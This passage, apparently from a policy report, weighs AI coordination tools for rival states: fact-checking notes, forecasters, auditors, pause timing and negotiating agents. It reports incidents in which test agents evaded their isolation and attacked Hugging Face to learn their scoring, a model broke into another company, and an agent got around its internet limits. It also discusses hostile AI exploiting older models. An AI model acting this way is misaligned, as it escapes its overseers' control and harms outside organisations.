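- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a line of disagreement. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

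X shows the note to everyone only if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40. Approval from both camps raises *i*ₙ, while approval from only one camp raises the product of the *f* terms instead.

For example, suppose 90 raters have position +1 and 10 have position −1, all are equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0), and *μ* is 0.3. They rate two notes.

| | Helpful ratings from the 90 | Helpful ratings from the 10 | Overall approval | *f*ₙ | *i*ₙ | Shown? |
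|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| Bridging note | 72 | 8 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

The partisan note is more popular, but all its support comes from one side. The formula gives it 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 from the 90 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 from the ten. The bridging note gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 from both groups.

The real system estimates all the terms together and penalises large values, five times as heavily for the *i* terms as for the *f* terms. It therefore tends to attribute approval to a shared viewpoint where possible. The penalty also keeps the terms for a note with few ratings close to zero.

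A version for rival states would need changes. X models disagreement along a single dimension, which in practice roughly follows left and right in politics. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X does this to avoid reading patterns into sparse data, and that more dimensions are expected as the data grow. With only one, a note about Chinese AI could win over American progressives and conservatives and still strike Chinese readers as propaganda. The system can bridge two countries only if people from both take part and the model can detect the split between them.

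A government could also organise raters to imitate both camps. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) describes some of X's defences, such as detecting groups of accounts that rate together and collecting more ratings before making a note's status final. An intelligence service would be harder to defend against than most groups that try to manipulate a social network.

### Accuracy, speed and notes written by AI

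The most direct accuracy figure is encouraging but covers only notes about COVID-19 and vaccines. Allen and colleagues examined such notes in 2024 and found 97% of them entirely accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) summarises this and other research, including a finding by Slaughter and colleagues that reposts fell by 46% once a note appeared. People who see a post before its note appears may never learn of the correction, so speed matters a great deal.

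X has let AI systems propose Community Notes since September 2025, but human volunteers still decide which notes appear by rating them. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that the number of notes shown each day had risen 86% a year later. In June 2026, the company's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown on X while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the AI's note came first 60% of the time.

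An outside test had more mixed results. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months from November 2025 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. In one version of their analysis, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about ten points higher on a 100-point scale, but right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher. X showed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones. X at first gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI's notes usually came later and received fewer ratings. This explains at least part of the gap.

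These figures measure how helpful people find the notes, which is not quite the same as how accurate the notes are. SpaceXAI trains its AI writer partly on notes that people liked before, so the writer could learn to sound balanced as well as to be right. Most proposed notes never win broad agreement. Even among human notes that get enough ratings to judge, X shows only about one in ten. The absence of a note is therefore very weak evidence that a post is true, and governments shouldn't rely on it.

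### Tracking sources and claims

Forethought (2026) proposes extending Community Notes to content everywhere and adding tools that track sources and claims over time. With reliability tracking, a reader could see a speaker's record on a topic, and statements from speakers with poor records would carry a warning. For example, if a developer had announced safety tests on five earlier models but carried them out on only two, an official reading its next promise would see that record.

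Provenance tracing would let a reader see where a claim came from and how robust it is. This matters because repetition can look like confirmation. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has broken an agreement, then reads five reports that it has. Each report is three times as likely to appear if the accusation is true than if it is false. The government should raise its estimate to about 96% if the reports are independent, but only to 25% if all five repeat one anonymous source.

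Both tools are difficult to use in diplomacy because officials often speak too vaguely to be proved wrong later, and whoever decides that a statement was false has a good deal of power. An important claim may also rest on a spy or a secret satellite that a government won't reveal to support its case. A confidential auditor might one day check such a source and report only how far it supports the claim, but it would first need a way to handle forged evidence.

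Forethought also proposes tools that would highlight misleading rhetoric and test AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation. These are design sketches, so nobody yet knows how accurate the tools would be or whether rivals would use them. A related proposal, to make a superforecaster's estimate as easy to get as a web search result, is closer to reality because the forecasting startups already sell something similar.

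### The abilities that inform also persuade

A system that can find relevant facts and explain them clearly can also use them to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or AI persuader without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something non-political, and how much further AI moved it.

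| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's extra shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching them with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

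AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods, as their sense that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

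Most of the effect faded among people who answered again five to ten months later. The shift from AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift from human persuaders fell from 7.3 to 0.4. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, whereas officials have colleagues who can check a claim before anyone acts on it. But AI could talk to voters and legislators many times during a treaty debate, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

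Persuasion can also do good. Hackenburg and colleagues note that many facts delivered quickly could leave people better informed if the facts are true, though accuracy varied widely between the AI models they tested. A fluent explanation may convince people even when it is wrong. Designers can reduce this risk by separating the argument for a forecast from its probability, which anybody can later check against the outcome. A government could read the probability first, limit the explanation to a few claims with sources, and have its staff verify them.

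### Would a government accept a rival's forecast?

A good general record is probably not enough reason to trust a rival's forecasting model. The rival could build a model that gives its best estimate on every question except the one that matters. Suppose a model answers 300 questions and shifts a single answer by 30 percentage points. That worsens its expected Brier score on that question by 0.09, but its average by only 0.0003, which is too small to notice. This mistrust is already visible in the industry, where one founder of a forecasting startup told Hürriyet Daily News that he was a little scared that Russia or China might have better systems.

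Taking the median of several models' forecasts limits how far any one model's maker can shift the result. If three models put the chance of an accident at 20%, 35% and 70%, the median is 35%. The maker of the third model can raise its figure to 99% without changing the median, and lowering it can bring the median down only to 20%. The makers should be independent of one another, with at least one that neither government controls. Even then, the median gives no protection if every model draws on the same planted news story. Combining models may also improve accuracy. In the Metaculus tournament, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

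Two governments could go further by testing forecasting tools together. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a simple precedent. It presents forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side, with the AI systems' reasons. The governments could do the same with questions they wrote together, such as how a new model will score on a safety test that nobody has run yet, or what inspectors will find at a pilot site. Each could run copies of the other's model on its own computers and hide sensitive questions among ordinary ones. Each could also give the model an invented crisis twice, swapping the countries' names the second time, to see whether the forecast changed.

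Such a test would build common knowledge as well as measure accuracy, because each government would see the other accept the rules and receive the same scores. They could agree in advance how to respond to a result, for example that their officials would meet within a week if the median accident risk exceeded 20%. If each question takes four months to resolve, a year allows only three rounds in sequence, and faster AI would not shorten that wait. Governments would therefore have to start building a record well before they needed to rely on it.

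### Readiness for use between rivals

AI forecasters are the coordination tool closest to ready for serious use by one side. A government can already use them alongside human forecasters on public questions that will resolve within months, keeping a record of every score. It should give them much less weight on conditional questions, events years away and secret programmes, because their tournament results are a poor guide to their accuracy in these areas.

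Community Notes works at scale on public claims, and AI now writes a large share of its notes. There is no comparable evidence that it can find common ground between rival states, and it can't settle disputes about classified evidence. Reliability tracking and provenance tracing are suitable for trials on published statements and documents, where people can check the tools' output for mistakes.

None of these tools is ready to serve as an agreed source of fact between hostile governments. Forecasting tools now need a shared testing record more than they need better accuracy on ordinary questions, and companies that sell forecasts to hedge funds have little reason to build that record.

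## Estimating whether a tool will arrive before the danger it answers

To judge whether a tool will arrive in time, a funder has to estimate when it will be in use and when the danger will arrive. The estimates will be rough, but they can show whether speeding up the tool by a few months has a fair chance of changing which comes first, or almost no chance.

1. Name the danger as an event that outsiders could recognise. "Advanced AI" is too vague to have a date, but "a developer lets AI systems run most of its research" could have one.
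2. Name the tool that answers it and the job the tool must be doing by then. Here, a confidential auditor would confirm to a rival that people still run the developer's research.
3. Split the tool's date into four parts: the date when AI is capable enough, the time engineers then need to build the tool, the time the parties need to trust it, and the time institutions need to adopt it. The last three parts make up the adoption lag.
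4. Split the danger's date in the same way. Somebody has to turn the capability into a working system, trust it and put it to use.
5. Compare the two dates, allowing for uncertainty in both, and work out how far an investment would move the tool's date.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Both columns measure time from the date when AI can carry out a research project lasting several weeks, since an auditor that can't follow such a project can't judge who is running it. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations, which measure uncertainty. On a bell curve, about two thirds of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the average.

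| Stage after AI becomes capable enough | Auditor, in months | AI-run research, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 4 (3) | 4 (3) |
| Trust-building | 6 (6) | 0 |
| Adoption | 8 (8) | 8 (5) |
| Total | 18 | 12 |

The developer doesn't need a rival's trust to use its own system, so its entry for trust-building is zero. The auditor should therefore arrive six months after the danger. If the five uncertain stages are independent, the standard deviation of that gap is

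√(3² + 6² + 8² + 3² + 5²) ≈ 12 months.

Let *m* be the expected delay, *s* the counterfactual speed-up and *σ* the standard deviation, all in months. The chance that the tool comes first is

Φ((*s* − *m*)/*σ*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations from the average. Without a speed-up, this is Φ(−0.5), or 31%.

| Expected position of the tool | No speed-up | 3 months faster | 6 months faster |
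|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months before the danger | 84% | 89% | 93% |
| 6 months after | 31% | 40% | 50% |
| 12 months after | 16% | 23% | 31% |
| 24 months after | 2% | 4% | 7% |

If a tool is expected to arrive six months late, speeding it up by three months raises the chance that it arrives in time by nine percentage points. A speed-up of one month, near the low end of Forethought's range, adds only three points, while a full year raises the chance from 31% to 69%. If the tool is expected to be 24 months late, a three-month speed-up adds less than two points.

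The benefit of a speed-up also depends on how uncertain the dates are. If the standard deviation were 4 months instead of 12, a three-month speed-up would raise the chance of the tool arriving before the danger from 7% to 23%. If it were 24 months, the same speed-up would raise the chance only from 40% to 45%. Funders who know very little about either date should therefore expect less from a small speed-up than the worked example suggests.

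A bell curve is also too symmetrical to describe when a tool will arrive. The tool can't arrive before AI is capable enough, but a ministry can leave it unused for years, as the American military did with the coded locks on its nuclear weapons. The funder also has to shorten the whole sequence, since finishing the auditor's software three months sooner gains nothing if officials from the two sides still need the same time to agree on how to test it.

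### Why the lags decide the order

In the example, the tool and the danger rest on the same underlying AI models. If *C* is the date when those models become capable enough, the gap is

(*C* + 18) − (*C* + 12) = 6 months,

and *C* cancels out. If AI reaches the required level in January 2028, the danger arrives in January 2029 and the auditor in July 2029. If AI gets there a year earlier, both arrive a year earlier and the auditor is still six months late. A funder who can't predict AI progress can therefore still compare the lags. Shortening the auditor's adoption lag can change the order, but a faster general-purpose model can't do so by itself.

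Faster AI progress does not always bring a tool and the danger it answers forward by the same amount. A chip register needs little AI, so faster progress brings the danger sooner but not the register. A tool may also need more capable AI than the danger does. If it needs AI that can handle tasks eight times as long, that AI will arrive 12 months later if the task length AI can handle doubles every four months, but only six months later if it doubles every two. Faster progress shortens this delay, and it also shortens a tool's head start when the danger needs the more capable AI.

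AI could shorten some lags more than others. Suppose it halves all engineering time and the time a developer needs to hand its research over to AI, while diplomats and inspectors work at their usual speed. The danger's lag falls from 12 months to 6, but the auditor's falls only from 18 to 16. The expected delay grows to 10 months, and the chance that the auditor comes first drops to about 20% if the uncertainty stays the same.

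During a delay, the AI models that a tool must guard against also become more capable. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a delay of *t* months multiplies it by 2^(*t*/4), which is about 1.7 for three months and 8 for 12 months. Engineers might test an auditor against forgeries made by current AI models, but a year later it would face models that can complete tasks eight times as long.

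### How fast AI is improving

The four-month figure comes from measurements with large uncertainties. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the working time a human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In its January estimates, the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

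METR warned that the trend depends partly on which tasks it uses. When it changed the set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

The measurements became even less certain as models began to solve the hardest tasks. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, that range covers about 15 months of progress. Uncertainty about what AI can do today may therefore be larger than the speed-up a funder hopes to buy.

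METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a tool delayed by a year would arrive when models can finish tasks about 10 times as long.

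AI did much worse on tasks where success depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A confidential AI auditor or mediator needs judgement, while many cyberattacks have a clear test of success. A dangerous capability may therefore arrive before the tool that answers it, even when both rely on the same model.

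Official testers have also seen rapid progress. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, performance in some areas doubles every eight months, and models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In May 2026, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time at 4.2 months, using a stricter version of METR's horizon that requires success 80% of the time. During a one-year delay, capability would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the earlier rate and about 7 at the later one.

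### Which dangers have arrived

AI systems can now break into real organisations. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's August *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring worked.

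Meta's Muse Spark model also broke into another company's systems after an outside testing company mistakenly gave it internet access, according to an account from Meta quoted on Simon Willison's blog. Meta compared the case to earlier ones at OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI's risk ratings rose almost as fast as the incidents accumulated. In February, as a precaution, it treated a new model's cyber abilities as "High" for the first time. On 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra became the company's first model at the next level, "Critical". Experts expect even delay-based location checks on chips to take longer than those seven months to be ready.

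The Critical rating is OpenAI's own judgement of what the model can do, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber abilities. In the worked example's terms, the capability has arrived, but safeguards still delay attackers from using it. People also dispute how dangerous such models are. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes an argument over Anthropic's Claude Mythos in which the security expert Bruce Schneier called the company's warnings a marketing stunt. The main disagreement is whether Mythos finds and exploits software flaws much better than earlier models.

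AI also speeds up AI research, at least at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

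Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The figure could also be too low as a guide to the future if AI takes over more of the research.

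AI-run research, the danger in the worked example, has not arrived. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists people rather than making fully independent contributions, though METR saw signs that this would change soon. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

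### How far behind the tools are

Human institutions have sometimes moved quickly. The UK AI Security Institute began testing leading models in November 2023, eight months after the release of GPT-4. METR examined Anthropic in 11 weeks, using interviews and secret data much as a confidential auditor would. But Anthropic finished training two more models while METR was working.

Reports for governments face the same problem. The first International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025 with the backing of 30 countries. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain why they had to publish an update before the next annual edition. Between January and August, the length of software tasks that the best AI systems could complete half the time grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours.

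The table compares four dangers with tools that could help rivals contain them.

| Danger | Position in late 2026 | Tool | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents break into real organisations | Arrived, in tests that went wrong | Attested tests showing that a rival's model meets agreed cyber limits | Prototype, and current hardware is too weak against a state |
| AI greatly speeds up AI research | Probably arrived at Anthropic | Confidential auditor of a developer's research records | Ready for low-stakes trials only |
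| AI runs most research at a leading developer | Not yet arrived | Location checks and power monitoring to enforce a limit on training | One to two years for location checks, and single-chip prototypes for power monitoring |
| AI systems escape human control on a large scale | Not yet arrived | Hardware pause | Proposal, and existing chips lack the component |

The tools for the first two dangers are too late for the first appearance of those dangers, but they could still arrive before a worse version. A funder should name the next stage, such as the theft of a Critical model by a criminal group, and estimate the dates again for that stage. There is more time to build the tools in the last two rows, although the hardware pause would take years to reach enough of the world's chips.

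### Fast and slow forecasts

Those who expect fast progress extrapolate from Anthropic's acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI develops its own more capable successors, may be less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who extrapolates that Claude will be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and will plausibly be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident.

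Evidence for the slow view comes from work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks only up to about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's data for unclear instructions and faulty tools to get the second figure. Benchmark estimates are 33 times longer than that figure. If real-world performance also doubled every four months, it would take about 20 months to reach the current benchmark level. Naam thinks it will take longer because the gap is growing.

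OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives some support to both views. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of its AI agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents improved rapidly but still failed at most of the longer tasks. Their success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

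The two sides disagree about whether AI is ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. Mowshowitz thinks it is several months ahead, because research at Anthropic has already roughly doubled in speed. Naam thinks the scenario's estimate of the length of real tasks AI can handle was more than 100 times too high. Both could be right if AI speeds up research mainly by doing many small tasks for people who make the important decisions. In that case, the main uncertainty about AI-run research is when AI will be able to make those decisions itself.

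There are other reasons to expect a slowdown. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Its median forecast is still that artificial general intelligence will arrive in three years.

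Recent forecasting errors give some reason to take the fast view seriously. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes making a forecast of software progress for 2026 and finding it much too conservative within weeks. However, the forecast concerned benchmark tasks, which Naam argues are a poor guide to ordinary work.

A funder doesn't have to settle the dispute before acting. If a tool uses the same AI as the danger, a slower forecast delays both and may not change which comes first. If the tool depends mainly on hardware and diplomacy, a slower forecast changes the odds a great deal. Such a tool, if it needs two more years with the same 12-month standard deviation, has a 16% chance of arriving first when the danger is one year away and an 84% chance when the danger is three years away.

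Yet a three-month speed-up adds seven percentage points in the first case and five in the second, so people with very different forecasts could agree on the value of the same investment. They would disagree much more about whether it was enough, because someone who expects the danger in one year would still see a 77% chance that the tool came too late.

### Running tools on older models

A coordination tool doesn't have to use the newest AI. One critic worried that AI delegates, mediators and auditors would give a hostile AI system many ways to influence human decisions. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that he was more concerned about people manipulating the tools. He argued that many tools could work with AI not much more capable than today's, while an AI would have to be considerably more capable to scheme effectively.

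He agreed it was plausible that the world would then rely on an older, better-understood model while much more capable ones existed. People could also run old and new models in parallel and investigate where their answers differed.

This would help with timing because engineers and officials could begin work before the dangerous capability arrives. In the worked example, suppose a model good enough for the auditor appears 12 months before one able to run research. The auditor would then be expected six months before the danger instead of six months after, and its chance of arriving first would rise from 31% to 69%. Staying with one model would also preserve the track record that people's trust is based on.

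The disadvantage of using an older model is that it may face much more capable opponents. It could safely compare chip serial numbers with a register, but might miss forged records made by a model a year ahead of it. Parallel checking helps more when there are many errors to find. If an older model has a 20% chance of noticing each distortion, it has an 89% chance of noticing at least one of ten. But if a newer model distorts only the answer that matters, the older model would miss it 80% of the time.

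Another critic worried that clever, hostile AI systems might coordinate with older, simple, obedient ones more easily than people can. Even older models with no harmful aims would then give a hostile system more parts of society to exploit. Cotton-Barratt accepted that serious misalignment would be a problem if nobody was watching for it. Designers can reduce the danger by limiting what the older model controls and making it report to people rather than act.

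A treaty body would also need lasting access to the model. METR couldn't include some earlier models in its new estimates because they were no longer publicly available. An agreement could require the developer to give both sides a secure copy, so that neither depends on the developer to keep an old model running.

### Buying time with a pause

In the timing model, a pause delays the danger while work on the tool continues. Buterin has proposed a pause of one to two years. If nobody evaded it, a one-year pause would raise the auditor's chance of coming first from 31% to 69%, and a two-year pause would raise it to 93%. A two-week pause would add between one and two percentage points.

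The pauses of 2026 were mostly short and covered only part of a developer's work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

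In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Later that month, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised tasks, Reuters reported.

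Evidence since then shows little sign of a general slowdown. METR estimates that in October, after Amodei's appeal, Anthropic was moving at twice its earlier pace. The company also finished training another model in September or October. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, 62% more than in September, despite the restrictions on its most capable models.

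The developers did put more effort into safety. OpenAI's recorded staff time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and grew faster after the Hugging Face attack. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, promised new safety measures and described outside evaluators working inside the company as part of its commitment to a slower pace, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Those evaluators could give rivals some of the evidence they would need for a joint pause. But most safety work inside one company does little to help its rivals trust a common inspection system sooner.

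A pause by one developer may also delay the danger by less than the length of the pause. If a second developer is six months behind the leader and keeps going, a year's pause by the leader delays the danger by only six months. The auditor then has a 50% chance of arriving first, rather than 69%.

The terms of the pause also affect whether a tool arrives in time. A ban on all tool use by the most capable models would stop a confidential auditor that ran on one of them. Governments could avoid this by exempting agreed protective work, but a developer might use the exemption to hide forbidden research. An auditor running on an older model would need no exemption, and its builders could use the whole pause to test it with both sides.

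## What happens when only some states or developers have the tools

A coordination tool may be ready in one country years before another has anything like it. Some tools, such as a confidential auditor or a common mediator, do almost nothing for a party that has them alone, while others help their owner whether or not anybody else has them.

| Tool | Value to a party that has it alone | Likely effect on its rival |
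|---|---|---|
| Confidential auditor, agreed power sensors, training records | Almost none without the rival's cooperation | Little, unless the rival lets in a tool whose weaknesses only the builder knows |
| Common mediator | None | None |
| AI analysis of satellite images and other intelligence | High | More trouble hiding violations, and also legitimate secrets |
| Negotiating delegate | Better terms | Worse terms, perhaps without noticing |
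| Forecaster | Better decisions and earlier warnings | Uncertainty about what the owner knows |

### When one side can see the other

In the racing game, each side chose without seeing the other's choice. Suppose instead that only one side, the observer, has a tool that reveals the other's choice before the observer makes its own. The payoffs are the same invented ones as before, so the results are an illustration and not a finding about real states.

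In the assurance game, the observer answers restraint with restraint, because it gets 4 that way and would get 3 by racing, and it answers racing with racing. The other side can work this out, so it holds back, expecting 4 from restraint and 2 from racing. Both sides reach their best outcome even though only one has a tool.

The side under observation still needs some confidence in what the observer wants. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to the observer having assurance-game payoffs rather than those of the prisoner's dilemma. An observer with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would exploit restraint and leave the other side with 0. Restraint therefore has an expected payoff of 4*q*, compared with 2 for racing, so restraint is better when *q* is above one half. Without the tool, a side had to be more than two thirds confident that the other would hold back. The tool lowers the threshold because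 the observed side can't race unnoticed and get 3.

Even an imperfect tool can make restraint the better choice for the side being observed. Suppose the tool gives a clean report 90% of the time when that side is restraining and 20% of the time when that side is racing, and the observer acts on the report. The observed side then gets 3.6 on average from restraint and 2.2 from racing.

All this assumes that the other side knows about the tool. If the observer keeps it secret, a rival that thinks the observer is as likely to hold back as to race will race, the observer will notice and race too, and each will get a payoff of 2. Yet a government that describes its intelligence tools also teaches its rival how to evade them. In 1979, for example, the United States feared that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of American reconnaissance satellites, and members of Congress questioned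 whether satellites could still verify the SALT II arms treaty (Vaynman 2021, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*).

In the prisoner's dilemma, an observer that sees the other side show restraint does better by racing, getting a payoff of 5 instead of 4. The other side expects this, so it never shows restraint. Both end up with 2, the same as without the tool.

Penalties can make an agreement possible, but only if they deter both sides, so the earlier condition, *dF* > 1, has to hold for each side separately. Suppose the penalty is 2, the observer catches 90% of the other side's violations, and the other side's spies catch 20% of the observer's. Then *dF* is 1.8 for the other side but 0.4 for the observer, so the penalty doesn't deter the observer. Even a perfect tool for the observer wouldn't change that. The agreement becomes possible if the other side's detection rate rises to 60%, or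 if the penalty rises to 6.

An observer in this position has a selfish reason to give its rival a comparable tool, because its payoff is 2 while only it can see what the other side does, and could be 4 under an agreement that binds both.

Whether leaders think they are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on what they believe the winner of an AI race would gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing take for granted. They doubt that the winner could dominate the losers completely, and they argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too. If leaders came to agree, a monitoring tool that only one side had would be much less threatening. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the opposite case, in which a leading state expects a lasting monopoly from its advantage and so has no reason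 to join even a modest scheme whose members warn each other of large training runs.

If only one government has a good forecaster, it can't easily use its forecasts to calm a rival, because the rival has reason to distrust any forecast that would lead it to slow down.

### When one side has the better negotiator

The best direct evidence on unequal negotiating tools comes from an office market for second-hand goods. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how 69 Anthropic employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then did all the bargaining without asking the employees to approve anything. In the market whose trades people actually carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

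Anthropic also ran three copies of the market for research. In two of the four markets, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest, and didn't know which they had. Those with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

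People with the weaker agent, Haiku, mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In Anthropic's office market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher opening prices that aggressive sellers asked. In the much larger negotiation tournament, agents with forceful instructions won more per deal. The two designs differed too much to show why the results conflict, but the office market suggests that a party with a weaker model can't make up for it by telling the model to be tough.

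Project Deal is weak evidence about states. The participants were volunteers bargaining with colleagues over small sums, and Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive. A government would have analysts study an offer before accepting it, and its delegate would ask for instructions. The experiment also doesn't show whether a party would negotiate at all if it knew it had the weaker agent. A government that thinks its delegate is outmatched can stay away from the talks.

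However, people could also fail to notice worse representation in diplomacy. The employees had trouble telling that one agent had served them worse even though they saw the results of all four markets, and a foreign ministry sees only the treaty it signed. The ministry could get a rough comparison by having its own delegate and a stronger model each represent it in simulated talks, then comparing the terms they get.

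If one side has a better AI delegate than the other, the result is more likely to be a lopsided agreement than a race. The danger is that the losing side later discovers how much it gave away and no longer feels bound by the agreement.

### When everyone knows more about the race

An intelligence tool may reveal both whether a rival is keeping a promise and how far it has got. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in their model that knowing a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous.

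- Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1.
- The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. Cutting corners therefore helps a team win.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster. The number *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

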